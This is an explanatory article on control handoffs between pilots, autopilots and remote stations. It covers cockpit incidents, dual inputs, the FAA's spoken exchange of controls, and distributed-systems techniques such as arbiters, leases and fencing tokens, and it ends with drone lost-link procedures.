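The two pilots' panels could have shown different information. The aircraft had two autopilots with mismatched computers, one of which released altitude hold at 15 pounds and the other at 20. If the more sensitive one had been in use, a push of between 15 and 20 pounds would have removed "ALT" from the captain's panel but left it on the first officer's, giving him false assurance that the autopilot was holding the altitude. The NTSB thought the other autopilot was probably in use, in which case both panels were correct, and it did not treat the mismatch as critical.

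### Was the autopilot to blame?

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes. The altimeters and vertical speed indicators showed the descent throughout. The NTSB also noted that after the crew engaged the autopilot, "positive delegation of aircraft control was not accomplished", and it faulted the captain for not making sure one pilot was always watching the flight.

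Still, the design made the lapse more dangerous. Eastern required its pilots to fly the autopilot in command modes only, and the NTSB thought this might have kept them from learning how control wheel steering behaved. The crew did not know how little force it took to change the aircraft's path. A clear warning when altitude hold dropped out would have reached them almost five minutes before the crash, while the aircraft was still at 2,000 feet. They might not have reacted to it, though, since they missed the chime.

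Later Airbus aircraft let pilots deliberately override the autopilot and warn them when it disengages. According to FlyByWire's documentation for a simulated A320, the autopilot locks the pilots' sidesticks in the neutral position. A pilot who pushes past a set force unlocks them, which disengages the autopilot and triggers an alert. The force threshold makes accidental disengagement less likely, and the alert gives the crew a chance to notice if it still happens.

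### Two pilots on two sidesticks

Pilots can also fight each other for control. Normally one is the *pilot flying* and the other is the *pilot monitoring*, who watches the instruments and handles the radio. Both have a full set of controls, so the pilot monitoring can intervene at any moment.

On an Airbus with sidesticks, each pilot has a small stick that does not move when the other pilot moves theirs. If both use their sticks at once, the computers add the two inputs and cap the result at what one stick could command alone. With +1 as full nose-up and −1 as full nose-down:

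order = captain's input + co-pilot's input, limited to between −1 and +1

If one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes fully forward, their inputs cancel out and the aircraft follows neither of them. If both pull back halfway, the aircraft receives a full nose-up order that neither pilot asked for.

When this happens, two green lights come on and a voice announces "DUAL INPUT". The warning doesn't indicate which pilot should stop, so each stick has a takeover button, which also disconnects the autopilot. Under the rules described in the forum thread *A320 Dual input and side-stick priority*, the last pilot to press and hold the button has priority, and the computers ignore the other stick. When both pilots release their buttons, the computers go back to adding the two sticks' inputs. After 30 seconds the priority locks in, so a pilot whose colleague's stick is jammed doesn't have to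 keep holding the button. Pressing the button on the stick that lost priority cancels the lock.

A red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost priority, and a voice announces which side has it. According to A320Sim's *Sidestick Priority*, the pilot who has taken over also sees a green light while the other stick is away from neutral, a sign that the other pilot may still be trying to fly.

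Either pilot can take priority back by pressing the button again, so the mutual pre-emption that Tessier and Dehais warned about remains possible. But after every press it is clear to the computers which pilot has priority, which is not the case when they sum both pilots' inputs.

### Linked columns at Paris

On 5 April 2022, two Air France pilots made opposing control inputs on a Boeing 777 for most of a minute without realising it, even though their control columns were linked. Most Boeings and many smaller airliners have columns linked by a mechanism. When one pilot pulls, the other column moves too, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing, which should make a fight obvious.

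Flight 011 from New York was descending through cloud towards Paris-Charles de Gaulle, with the co-pilot flying by hand and the captain monitoring. The co-pilot said he was surprised by the aircraft's bank angle, which was only about half a degree to the right, according to *Other reports* from the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. He then began making larger movements of the wheel. By the time he called for a go-around, at about 1,100 feet, the aircraft was banking six degrees to the left. The investigators found nothing wrong with the flight controls.

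The co-pilot pulled back harder than a go-around requires. The captain, who said he had put a hand on the controls to feel what the co-pilot was doing, probably pushed forward by reflex when the nose rose quickly. BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France* records that both men acted on the controls for 53 seconds. The link between their control columns gave way for 12 of those seconds. According to FlightGlobal, the nose rose to 24 degrees, compared with about 15 in a typical go-around. The captain eventually called out that he had control, and the crew landed safely on their second approach.

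The link is built to give way. If something jams one column, the other pilot must still be able to fly, so the 777's columns separate when the opposing forces differ by about 220 newtons (50 pounds). The computers then use the average:

order = (captain's column + co-pilot's column) ÷ 2

The mechanism responds the same way to a jam as to a colleague pushing the other way. The captain could not tell the difference and at first took the extra resistance for a jammed control. The captain at Nagoya was just as puzzled by the force on his column. A pilot who feels resistance may be unable to tell whether it comes from another person, an autopilot, a broken part or the air flowing over the tail.

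Once the columns separate, the aircraft's response also becomes harder to interpret. Moving one column by ten degrees shifts the average by only five, and the result depends on what the other pilot does meanwhile. The BEA's final report, quoted in the forum thread *Dual Input*, describes simulator tests in which some pilots found it hard to anticipate their colleague's actions. Others recognised the separation at once and called for one person to fly. Normal feel returned as soon as one pilot said "you have control" and let go.

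### How common are dual inputs?

After the incident, Air France searched its flight data for similar events. It found 0.4 dual inputs per 1,000 flights on the 777 in 2022. The rate for its Airbus fleet was 0.44, according to BEA's *Dual inputs*. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the 777 figure comes from a search for simultaneous forces lasting more than a second, whereas the BEA describes the Airbus figure as a rate of reported occurrences. Both figures come from a single airline.

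Most of the 777 cases were brief touches by the pilot monitoring during takeoff or just before touchdown. The airline looked back over five years and found no other case in which the columns separated. Linked columns therefore do not stop pilots from acting at the same time, though the data don't show whether they help pilots end it sooner. The 777 gives no dual-input warning, and its pilots reported a smaller proportion of these events than Airbus pilots did, which matters because an airline can't train crews to stop doing something that neither the crews nor the airline knows is happening.

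Column separation is more serious on the ATR 72, a turboprop, because pilots cannot reverse it in flight. Once separated, each column moves only the elevator on its own side. In February 2014, the captain of a Virgin Australia Regional ATR 72 feared that the aircraft was going too fast and took hold of the controls without saying so. The co-pilot, who didn't know, pushed the other way. The resulting loads badly damaged the tail and injured a cabin crew member. In April 2022, the columns of an Air Tahiti ATR 72 separated when both pilots tried to prevent a hard landing.

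Investigators disagree somewhat about how much training can do. Air France added training on dual inputs, and Boeing revised its documentation to stress that pilots should always know who has control. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigated the 2014 accident, expects dual inputs to continue for a range of reasons. It argues that training doesn't address the design of an aircraft that such inputs might damage. The BEA describes the captains' interventions in its three cases as instinctive reactions to danger, which supports the ATSB's view. Training may shorten such reactions but is unlikely to eliminate them.

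### "You have the flight controls"

On aircraft without a dual-input warning, the main safeguard is speech. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a three-step exchange, which FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) describes for an instructor handing over to a student:

| Step | Words | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructor: "You have the flight controls." | The student learns that the instructor wants to hand over |
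| 2 | Student: "I have the flight controls." | The instructor learns that the student has heard and accepted |
| 3 | Instructor: "You have the flight controls." | The student learns that the instructor heard the reply and has given up control |

Without the reply, the instructor might let go while the student was looking out of the window, leaving no one in control. The final confirmation assures the student that the instructor heard. Without it, the student might expect to feel the instructor's hands on the controls too. The FAA also recommends checking visually that the other person has the controls, because people sometimes say the words without acting on them.

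The order of events matters as much as the words. A student handing back control should keep flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls." Both may briefly hold the controls, which is usually safer than neither holding them. *You have the flight controls*, from AOPA, a US pilots' association, adds that both pilots should know who is *not* flying.

In an emergency, the FAA allows an instructor to take the controls unilaterally and calmly announce it, and the student is expected to let go. But on the Air Tahiti flight, both pilots kept acting on the controls after the captain had called out that he was taking over. The BEA considers the spoken rule fragile when events move quickly and the crew is under stress.

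An autopilot can take part in some of this exchange. When a pilot engages it, pressing the button is like the first step, and the mode display is like the reply. The pilot can complete the exchange by reading the mode and checking that the aircraft behaves as it should in that mode.

The exchange breaks down when an autopilot hands over to a pilot. A pilot who wants to hand over can keep flying while waiting for an answer, but an autopilot that drops a function has already stopped performing it, sometimes because a fault has left it unable to continue. It can sound an alarm until somebody presses a button, but pressing it proves only that somebody heard the alarm, not that anybody is flying. When altitude hold dropped out on Flight 401, there was no alarm to answer.

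Pilots can still use the exchange between themselves to settle who will watch the autopilot. On Flight 401, the captain ordered the autopilot on and the first officer acknowledged, but then both men worked on the light.

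## Can a protocol guarantee that no more than one party is in control?

The FAA's spoken exchange ends when the instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls." The instructor cannot be certain that the student heard this. The student could confirm it with a fourth sentence, but then could not be certain that the instructor had heard that one. This rarely matters in a cockpit, because the two sit side by side and can see each other's hands. Two control stations that share a drone have only radio messages, some of which are lost.

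No number of confirmations between the two parties can close this loophole. A designer can still guarantee that the machine obeys at most one of them at a time, but not by getting them to agree.

### Two generals

Computer scientists usually explain the limit with a story about two generals. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) credits it to Jim Gray, who described it in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure the other will too.

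General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Even if every message arrives, the generals never become sure enough to attack, because whoever sent the last one can't rule out that it was lost.

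The proof that no number of messages is enough goes step by step:

1. If no message arrives, B has never heard of the plan, so there is no joint attack.
2. Suppose that *k* delivered messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. The general who sends the last message has to attack without knowing whether it arrives.
3. The generals only ever attack together, so the other general must also attack, whether or not the last message arrives.
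4. The last message therefore made no difference, and *k* messages would have been enough after all. This contradicts step 2.

A handoff between two stations becomes the two generals problem if the designer requires that station A stop regarding itself as the holder at the exact moment station B starts, that neither switch unless the other is certain to, and that nothing change hands if no messages arrive. A protocol that meets all three conditions never completes a handoff.

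Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A joint attack requires all of these levels, and each delivered message adds at most one. The FAA's three sentences add three levels, which is enough in practice for two people who can also see each other.

A clock that everyone can read offers one way around the proof. At five o'clock, it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without any messages. Two stations could agree before takeoff that control of the drone passes from A to B at 14:00, and neither would need a confirmation. But the handoff would go ahead even if station B had lost power at 13:59. Messages over an unreliable link can't make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them, and that includes whether B is ready on the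 day.

The proof is about certainty, and a designer may accept very good odds instead. If a link loses one message in a hundred at random, all three copies of a message will be lost one time in a million. But radio links don't usually lose messages at random. A hill or a failed antenna blocks every copy at once, and may be the reason for the handoff.

### One record at the machine

The generals' problem concerns what two distant parties can know at the same time, but a single component at the machine, the *arbiter*, can decide which commands the machine carries out. It can store the name of one controller and ignore everyone else without needing anyone's agreement. This rules out the four of the sixteen combinations of authority and belief in which the machine obeys both parties.

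A protocol can guarantee that no more than one party is in control only if every command has to pass through it on the way to the *actuators*, the motors and valves that move the rudder, wheels or brakes. *Safe Caching in a Distributed File System for Network Attached Storage* (Burns, Rees and Long, 2000) describes the problem that arises when commands can bypass it. In Storage Tank, an IBM file system then in development, computers got permission to change a file from a server on one network, then wrote to shared disks over another. If the first network failed, the server could give a computer's permission to another computer, but the original one could still reach the disks and might not have detected the change. Older systems didn't have this problem because computers reached the disks through the server, so a computer that lost contact with the server also lost access to the disks.

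An operations centre that decides which station may fly a drone is in the same position as IBM's server if the stations send commands directly to the drone. It can withdraw a station's permission, but it can't stop that station's commands from arriving. An arbiter aboard the drone can block them.

The arbiter must also be able to refuse commands from a party that isn't in control. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's lock service, which uses *advisory* locks. When one program holds the lock on a file, another program can ignore the lock and write to the file. The callout "I have control" is also advisory. On the Air France 777 near Paris, there was nothing except habit and training to keep the second pilot's hands from affecting the flight path.

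A protocol's guarantee that no more than one party is in control covers only commands that travel by wire or radio. In most cars a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, so an arbiter can cut off the automation's steering but not the driver's.

An arbiter needs a separate record for each function, such as steering and speed, but it can change several records in one step. On the McCain, transferring control of both propeller shafts in one step would have prevented an interruption from leaving only one transferred.

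### The messages in order

Suppose two people at remote stations A and B can each drive the same car, and every message takes 100 milliseconds (ms) to arrive. A is driving. Times in the table are relative to the moment A's release reaches the car.

| Time of arrival | Message | Whose commands the car then carries out |
|---|---|---|
| −400 ms | B asks for control | A's |
| −300 ms | The arbiter asks B whether it is ready | A's |
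| −200 ms | B replies that it is ready | A's |
| −100 ms | The arbiter asks A to let go | A's |
| 0 ms | A confirms that it has stopped sending commands | Nobody's |
| 100 ms | The arbiter grants control to B | Nobody's |
| 200 ms | B's first command doubles as its confirmation | B's |
| 300 ms | The arbiter shows every station that B is the holder | B's |

From B's request to its first command, seven messages cross the link in 700 ms. The car has no commanding party only while the last two are in transit, which takes 200 ms. At 25 metres per second, the car travels 5 metres in that time.

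This is why the readiness check comes before the release. A person may need many seconds to get ready, and that delay does no harm while A is still driving. The check should cover both the person and the station's equipment, and compare the station's settings with those in force. It is harder for a machine to tell whether a person is really able to take over, and a station that was ready at −200 ms may still have failed by the time the grant arrives.

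The last step prevents some of the confusion aboard the McCain, but only if each screen shows the arbiter's record of who is in control instead of the station's own. Because of the generals' problem, no display can always be right, so the screen also needs to show when its information is old. If no update has arrived for half a second, showing "unknown" is more honest than showing the name of the last holder.

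*Protocol for the transition of control* (van Nunen, García-Sol and colleagues, 2015), from a European project on automated driving, sets out a protocol of this kind for cars that drive in a close line, or *platoon*. When a driver presses a button, the automation goes on standby. It becomes active only once a start signal from a roadside transmitter has also arrived, and a screen shows which state it is in. A driver who reads the screen can therefore avoid letting go of the wheel too early.

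To take control back, the driver presses a button again, and the automation first drops back from the car ahead, for example to a distance of two seconds (50 metres at 25 metres per second). Then it shows "take over" and sounds a buzzer. It keeps driving until the driver steers, brakes or accelerates, and only then switches off. In an emergency, the driver can skip these steps by pressing the brake pedal or an emergency button. The extra distance is useful because it gives the driver time to make and correct a mistake.

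### Which side should go first?

Both orders of handover have a drawback. In the platoon, the automation keeps control until the driver acts, while in the table, A gives up control before B has it.

If A releases first, the car gets no commands for 200 ms, but the two stations never act as holder at the same time. If the arbiter grants control to B first and accepts commands from both during the change, there is no gap, but control is contested. B's first command arrives 200 ms after the grant leaves the car. The arbiter then tells A to stop. That message takes 100 ms to arrive, and the last commands A sent before receiving it take another 100 ms to reach the car, so the car receives commands from both stations for 200 ms. If the message to A is lost, control stays contested for longer.

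An arbiter allows a third arrangement. It sends B the grant but keeps accepting A's commands until B's first command arrives, then switches in a single step. The car always has exactly one commanding party. Both stations still act as holder for 200 ms, from when B receives the grant until A is notified that it has lost control, but the car ignores everything A sends in that time because it arrives after the switch.

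For a planned handoff between two working stations in a moving car, the third arrangement looks best because A is still driving if B fails at the last moment. The FAA's spoken exchange follows the same principle. Releasing first suits a machine that can safely stand still for a moment, such as a robot arm, or one where a person could be hurt by working against a controller that has already lost authority.

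None of these orders helps if A has crashed or lost its radio link, because A will then neither drive nor answer the request to let go.

### Control that runs out

Two-party transfer gets stuck when one party can't answer, and unilateral transfer lets anyone take control by mistake. A *lease* is a compromise between the two. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) define it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. They designed it for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. While a computer has a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer doesn't respond, the server waits until the lease expires and then allows the change.

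In the car, the arbiter grants control for, say, 1.0 second at a time, and the holder keeps renewing it. If the renewals stop, the holder's authority ends without anyone having to consent.

The longest wait occurs when A falls silent just after renewing. Its renewal reaches the car at time zero together with its last command. The lease runs until 1.0 second, the grant reaches B at 1.1 seconds, and B's first command reaches the car at 1.2 seconds. At 25 metres per second the car has travelled 30 metres without a commanding party. In general:

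gap = lease length + 2 × one-way delay

This assumes that B was already waiting and ready. If nobody is waiting, the gap has no upper limit. Even when B is ready, a drifting car can reach the edge of its lane before the gap ends, so a fallback controller is needed to act in the meantime.

A shorter lease shortens the gap but gives the holder less time to renew. The delay is 100 ms in each direction in every row of the table. The last column shows how much of the lease is left when the holder receives the reply to a renewal request, 200 ms after sending the request.

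| Lease | Longest gap | Distance at 25 m/s | Lease left when the reply arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 10 m | None |
| 0.5 s | 0.7 s | 17.5 m | 0.3 s |
| 1.0 s | 1.2 s | 30 m | 0.8 s |
| 10 s | 10.2 s | 255 m | 9.8 s |

Gray and Cheriton recommended about 10 seconds for their files, where a silent computer would at worst make somebody else wait to save a document. They also warned that a very short lease is worse than none, because others still have to wait for it to expire while the holder can't use it. The first row is such a case. With a 1.0-second lease and a renewal every 200 ms, A can lose two renewals in a row and keep driving without interruption.

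A lease only protects against a controller that stops communicating. The McCain's lee helm would have kept renewing its lease automatically, whatever the sailor in front of it believed. A renewal sent by software shows only that the software is running. To protect against a distracted or unaware person, the renewal would have to depend on something the person does.

The arbiter can also end a lease on purpose by refusing to renew it. In the system Burns and colleagues describe, once the server has started to time out a computer's lease, it answers each further message from that computer with an explicit refusal. This immediately signals the computer to finish its work and stop. Silence would have been just as safe, but the computer would have kept sending requests. In a vehicle, refusing to renew a lease works as an override that takes effect within one lease length.

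### When must the holder stop?

The arbiter times the lease on its clock, while A uses its own clock to decide when to stop. A must stop by the time the lease expires on the arbiter's clock, or B could start while A still acts as the holder. This is difficult because A doesn't know exactly when its renewal reached the arbiter, and the two clocks may run at different speeds.

Burns and colleagues solve the first problem by having the holder count from the moment it sends the renewal. The arbiter can only start counting later, so A's count always begins first, however long the message takes. The holder could instead count from the arrival of the reply and subtract the usual delay, but this is safe only if the delay is no longer than usual. If A subtracts 100 ms from a 1.0-second lease and the reply took 400 ms, A will continue for 300 ms after its authority has ended.

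For the second problem, the designer needs to know the largest fraction *r* by which either clock can run fast or slow. Let *T* be the lease length and *x* the time that A may count on its own clock. If the arbiter's clock runs as fast as possible, the lease lasts only

T ÷ (1 + r)

in real time. If A's clock runs as slowly as possible, counting to *x* takes

x ÷ (1 − r)

in real time. The second must not exceed the first, which gives

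x ≤ T × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

A clock with an *r* of 0.0001 can gain or lose almost nine seconds a day, which is poor for a modern device. With a 1.0-second lease, A has to stop after 0.9998 seconds. Even with an *r* of one percent, A can use 0.98 seconds. Clock drift therefore takes up much less of the lease than the 200 ms that the renewal and its reply spend on the link.

The arbiter sends B's grant only after A's lease has ended, and B doesn't act as holder until the grant arrives. By then A has stopped. This holds however long the messages take and even if the two clocks show different times, because only the clocks' speeds matter. Burns and colleagues get the same result by putting the margin on the server's side instead, so the holder counts the full term and the server waits slightly longer.

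Gray and Cheriton point out that clock errors are dangerous in only one direction. If the arbiter's clock is faster or the holder's is slower than the designer allowed for, two controllers may act as holder at the same time. The opposite errors make the holder stop too early, which creates extra messages and, in a vehicle, an unnecessary gap in control. Clocks that jump are worse than clocks that drift. Kleppmann (2016) notes in *How to do distributed locking* that a computer's time of day may jump forwards or backwards when the computer corrects it against a time server. Leases therefore need a counter that measures elapsed time and that no correction can reset.

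B must count its first lease from a message it sent before the arbiter's clock started, and the natural choice is its "ready" message. But if B sends "ready" only once and then waits a full second for A's lease to run out, B's lease will have expired by its own count before the grant arrives. B should therefore repeat "ready" about every 200 ms while it waits, and the grant should identify the latest copy that reached the car.

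A holder that can't renew its lease also has to decide what to do in the time left. In IBM's system, the computer first tries to reach the server, then refuses new work, and finally saves any unsaved changes before the lease ends. A remote driving station has less than a second. It could use that time to warn the driver that control is about to lapse, so that she doesn't keep steering a car that no longer responds to her.

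### Commands that arrive late

Even if a holder follows these rules, its commands can arrive after its lease has ended. Its program may check the lease, find that 50 ms remain, and decide to send a steering command. If the computer then pauses the program for two seconds to do something else, the program will send the command when it resumes, after the lease has ended. Kleppmann explains that another check just before sending doesn't help, because the pause can fall between the check and the sending. Even without a pause, the network can delay a command that was sent on time.

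Such delays do happen. The database HBase once had this bug, and in an incident at the software company GitHub the network delayed some packets for about 90 seconds. A car at 25 metres per second covers more than two kilometres in that time. Both examples come from data centres. The software that runs a car's brakes works to much stricter time limits, but a remote driving station that uses an ordinary computer and a mobile phone network may not.

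*Grant numbers* deal with late commands, whatever delayed them. The arbiter gives each grant a number one higher than the last, and the holder attaches its number to every command. Suppose A is driving under grant 41:

| Time | Event | The arbiter's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A renews its lease and sends "steer left", which gets stuck in the network | Extends the lease to 1.0 s |
| 1.0 s | The lease expires | Raises the number to 42 and sends the grant to B |
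| 1.2 s | B's first command arrives, marked 42 | Carries it out |
| 1.5 s | "Steer left" arrives, marked 41 | Rejects it, because 41 is less than 42 |

In computing, these numbers are called *fencing tokens*. In Kleppmann's example, a storage service rejects a write with token 33 because it has already processed one with token 34. Ten years earlier, Burrows described programs at Google that used the same method. They sent the lock's latest acquisition number with each write, and the file server needed only one extra "if" statement to reject writes with older numbers.

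In the storage example, the service starts rejecting token 33 only when a write with token 34 arrives, so a late write with token 33 would still succeed if it arrived first. The car's arbiter issues the numbers itself and can reject 41 as soon as it creates 42, so "steer left" would have failed at 1.1 seconds too. This is another advantage of putting the arbiter next to the actuators.

The arbiter needs a grant number because the sender's name doesn't show whether a command is old. If B hands control back to A under grant 43, A is the legitimate holder again, but the arbiter can still identify A's earlier "steer left" as an old command because it carries the number 41.

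Grant numbers don't show the order of commands sent under the same grant. If B sends "brake" and then "release the brake", both carry the number 42, so the receiver can't tell from it whether they arrived in the wrong order. Each command therefore needs its own sequence number too. Grant numbers also don't prove who sent a command, because anyone can put 42 in a message. The arbiter has to check the sender's identity separately.

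Grant numbers stop every late command, but leases are still useful for more than dealing with a silent holder, because they also let a cut-off holder detect that it has lost control. Burns and colleagues considered having their disks simply refuse a cut-off computer. They found that the computer would keep working with outdated files and would not notice until it next tried to use the disk. Their system uses both leases and grant numbers. A remote driver in the same position would see a frozen picture, turn the wheel and wait for the car to respond. The car would reject her commands because of their old grant number, and her station could use the lease to detect that she was no longer driving.

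### What is left of the sixteen states?

With release before grant, leases and grant numbers, a controller that acts as holder always has control authority, because it starts only after receiving a grant and stops before its authority ends. This leaves five of the sixteen states. Two are sound, and the other three are cases of unclaimed control, in which the machine obeys A, B or neither while neither controller acts as holder.

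The protocol prevents contested control by leaving a gap in which no one is in control, lasting 0.2 seconds in an orderly handoff and up to 1.2 seconds after a sudden failure. This is worthwhile only if the system behaves safely during the gap. A second without commands makes no difference to a ship in open water, but for a car in a bend it may be worse than a brief contest between two competent drivers.

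"Belief" in this count means what a station's software has stored. The person at the station may not yet be aware of it, as on the McCain.

### If the arbiter fails

Everything so far depends on a single component. If it stops, no commands get through, and no one is in control of the car even though two capable drivers may be trying to steer it.

If the system that grants leases restarts, it may have lost its record of who was in charge. Gray and Cheriton's server stored only the length of the longest lease it had granted. After a restart, it waited that long before allowing any changes, so every old lease had expired by then. For the car, this would add a second to the restart time, during which the car would travel 25 metres.

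A vehicle's arbiter can avoid most of this wait if it saves the grant number in permanent memory *before* sending each grant. It can then issue 42 as soon as it restarts. A may keep acting as holder for up to a second, but its commands, marked 41, will fail. If the arbiter lost the number and issued 41 again, to B, it could no longer tell B's commands from A's. The arbiter can also save the holder's name and let A continue under a fresh lease, which is usually better for a car that was under control a moment ago.

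The usual protection against losing a single component is to have several. Two arbiters are not enough, because if they lose contact with each other, each may conclude that the other has failed and appoint its own holder. The arbiters then face the generals' problem themselves. With three or five arbiters, the protocol can require a controller to win votes from a majority of them. Any two majorities share at least one arbiter, and that arbiter will not vote for two holders at once, so two controllers cannot both have a majority at the same time.

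This works only as long as the shared member retains its vote. Kleppmann gives a counterexample for Redlock, which grants a lease to a client when a majority of five servers agree. One client obtains the lease from servers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, so its vote expires early, and a second client obtains the lease from servers 3, 4 and 5. Both clients now have a majority. The same can happen if server 3 crashes and restarts before saving its vote. Redlock's original author published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann accepted some of its points but not its conclusion. This example is a reason to use grant numbers in the car even when several arbiters vote.

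Voting also takes time. Burrows reports that Google's Chubby, which normally runs on five servers, typically needed a few seconds to elect a new leading server when the old one failed. Two recent elections had taken four and six seconds, and some took as long as 30. A car moving at 25 metres per second would travel 100 to 150 metres in four to six seconds, and 750 metres in 30. Arbiters inside one car could be much faster, since short cables would connect them and they wouldn't be spread across a data centre, but these figures show that a design that works well for files can't be used in a vehicle unchanged.

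An arbiter can also keep running but be wrong, for example because a memory fault has changed its record of who holds control. With three arbiters, the two working ones can outvote a faulty one if the steering motor follows only commands that at least two of them have passed. The motor's electronics are then the only place left where a single fault can let the wrong command through, but a circuit that only compares three signals is much easier to test than a complete arbiter.

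All the arbiters can lose power together, however many there are, so the fallback controller needs a route to the brakes that doesn't pass through any of them.

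## What takes over when nobody has accepted control?

A protocol that cuts off everyone whose authority has ended can leave a machine with no controller. In the car with one-second leases, this happens if station A's lease runs out before station B is ready.

The car keeps moving while nobody has accepted control. When commands stop arriving, an actuator may hold its last position or return to a resting one, and either could be wrong for the road ahead. Even to stop the car, something has to brake, keep it in its lane while it slows, and switch on the hazard lights.

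A safe default therefore has to be a *fallback controller* with its own sensors, power and control authority. The arbiter should record it as the holder and give it a grant number, so that A's late commands can't interfere with its braking. The fallback needs no time to get ready, so the arbiter can switch to it as soon as a lease expires. In the car, this limits the gap after A's last command to about 1.0 second, whether or not B is waiting. The arbiter also has to check constantly that the fallback works, and warn the current holder if it doesn't.

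A single fault can disable both the holder of control and the fallback. On 1 March 2015, a short circuit aboard an MQ-1B Predator drone overloaded both alternators and drained both batteries. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the power failure cut the satellite link and also kept the aircraft from flying its emergency route.

### Four defaults

A designer can let the old holder keep control until the new one confirms, let the automation carry on, stop the machine, or have it follow a plan loaded in advance. How well each works depends on the machine and where it is.

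| Default | Drone in cruise | Car in a motorway lane | Ship in a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old holder keeps control | Works while the old station has a link | Works if the old holder can still drive | Works if the old station can still steer |
| The automation carries on | Works until traffic, terrain or low fuel calls for a change | Works within the automation's limits, if it handles both steering and speed | Fails at the next bend if the autopilot only holds a heading |
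| The machine stops | Impossible for most winged aircraft; a multicopter can hover until its battery runs low | Risks a collision from behind | Takes a long way, and leaves the ship drifting |
| The machine follows a preset plan | Works if the plan is up to date | Needs a clear route to a hard shoulder or exit | Needs a safe anchorage and a way to avoid other ships |

The first default is usually best for a planned handoff that fails. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft Part IV* (2025) requires it for drones. The pilot who starts a handover stays responsible until the receiving pilot confirms that they have control, and the old station must be able to keep or regain control if the handover fails. But this default doesn't help when the old holder has failed.

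Letting the automation carry on gives people more time to take control. Similarly, when pilots of crewed aircraft lose their radio in cloud and outside radar coverage, they generally keep their last assigned speed and level for 20 minutes, according to IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations. In a channel, the same approach could fail in under a minute. If the channel bends by 20 degrees and a ship holds its old heading at 5 metres per second, it reaches a bank 60 metres to the side in about 35 seconds.

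A car that stops on a motorway becomes an obstacle, even if stopping seems cautious. Suppose the driver behind is travelling at 25 metres per second and recognises the stationary car from 80 metres away. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, she needs about 90 metres to stop, so she hits the car at nearly 40 km/h.

A ship that stops its propeller can still travel far, and its rudder works less well as the ship slows. Once the ship has stopped, a cross-current of only 0.25 metres per second carries it 60 metres sideways in four minutes. Dropping an anchor may help, but the ship may then block the channel.

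A small drone that stops can end up landing on whatever is below. In July 2021, a camera drone lost contact with its controller above a tower in Brighton, then descended onto it. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigation agency, could not determine the technical cause. CHIRP, a British safety reporting programme, describes a police drone that drifted out of sight over Poole in strong wind and lost communication. When its battery ran low, it began an automatic landing, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a balcony.

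A preset plan can take the machine somewhere safer, but it may be out of date. Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018) describes a pilot who tried to send a Reaper drone new emergency instructions before landing. The instructions never arrived because the pilot had switched off the drone's modem and a second Reaper on the ground was interfering with the signal. About a minute later, the crew cut the uplink, as the usual emergency procedure required, and the drone flew away from the airfield.

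These defaults work better in sequence than alone. The automation can keep the machine steady for a short time, then start a preset plan that ends with the machine landed, parked or at anchor. For an automated car, regulators call the last part a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

### What a large drone does when its link fails

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has adopted such a sequence for drones that fly internationally in the same airspace as airliners. Countries write its standards into their own rules. Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), with a start date set for 26 November 2026, covers the command link between the aircraft and the remote pilot station. The link has three states:

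| State | Condition | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The link is good enough for the pilot to manage the flight safely and in time | An interruption begins |
| Decision | The interruption has not yet exceeded the *decision time* | The link recovers, or the decision time runs out |
| Lost | The interruption has lasted longer than the decision time | The link recovers and the remote pilot takes a deliberate action |

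The link counts as interrupted if it goes completely silent, keeps cutting out, adds too much delay or delivers unreliable data. In the last three cases, a few commands may still get through, but the pilot can't safely fly the aircraft.

Either the system or the pilot can start the lost state. Under Sierra Leone's rules, the pilot does this after an interruption longer than the decision time. Under Fiji's, which don't mention the decision time here, the pilot must declare the link lost whenever it is too poor to manage the flight safely. ICAO's *Annex 10 Volume V and VI on RPAS C2 Link* (2020), which explains the original proposals, adds that a pilot may deliberately end a poor link if functions aboard the aircraft would be safer. The company that provides the link may not end it without the pilot's consent.

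Fiji's rules require a drone to be able to follow a "pre-programmed and predictable flight profile" once it loses its link to the pilot. Before the flight, the operator must make sure the drone will follow either ICAO's lost-link procedures or those the country has published. Air traffic controllers can't get instructions to the drone through its pilot after the link is lost, so they need to know where it will go to keep other aircraft out of its way.

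The aircraft also sets its transponder to code 7400, which identifies a lost link on controllers' screens. CANSO's *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), from the trade body for air traffic services, explains why the existing codes for radio failure (7600) and emergency (7700) don't fit. A drone without a link is usually still stable under its automatic systems, and a separate code leaves it able to signal an emergency if, say, its engine then fails. The pilot has to tell air traffic control as soon as practicable that the lost-link procedure has started, and again when the link is back.

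### How long should the machine wait?

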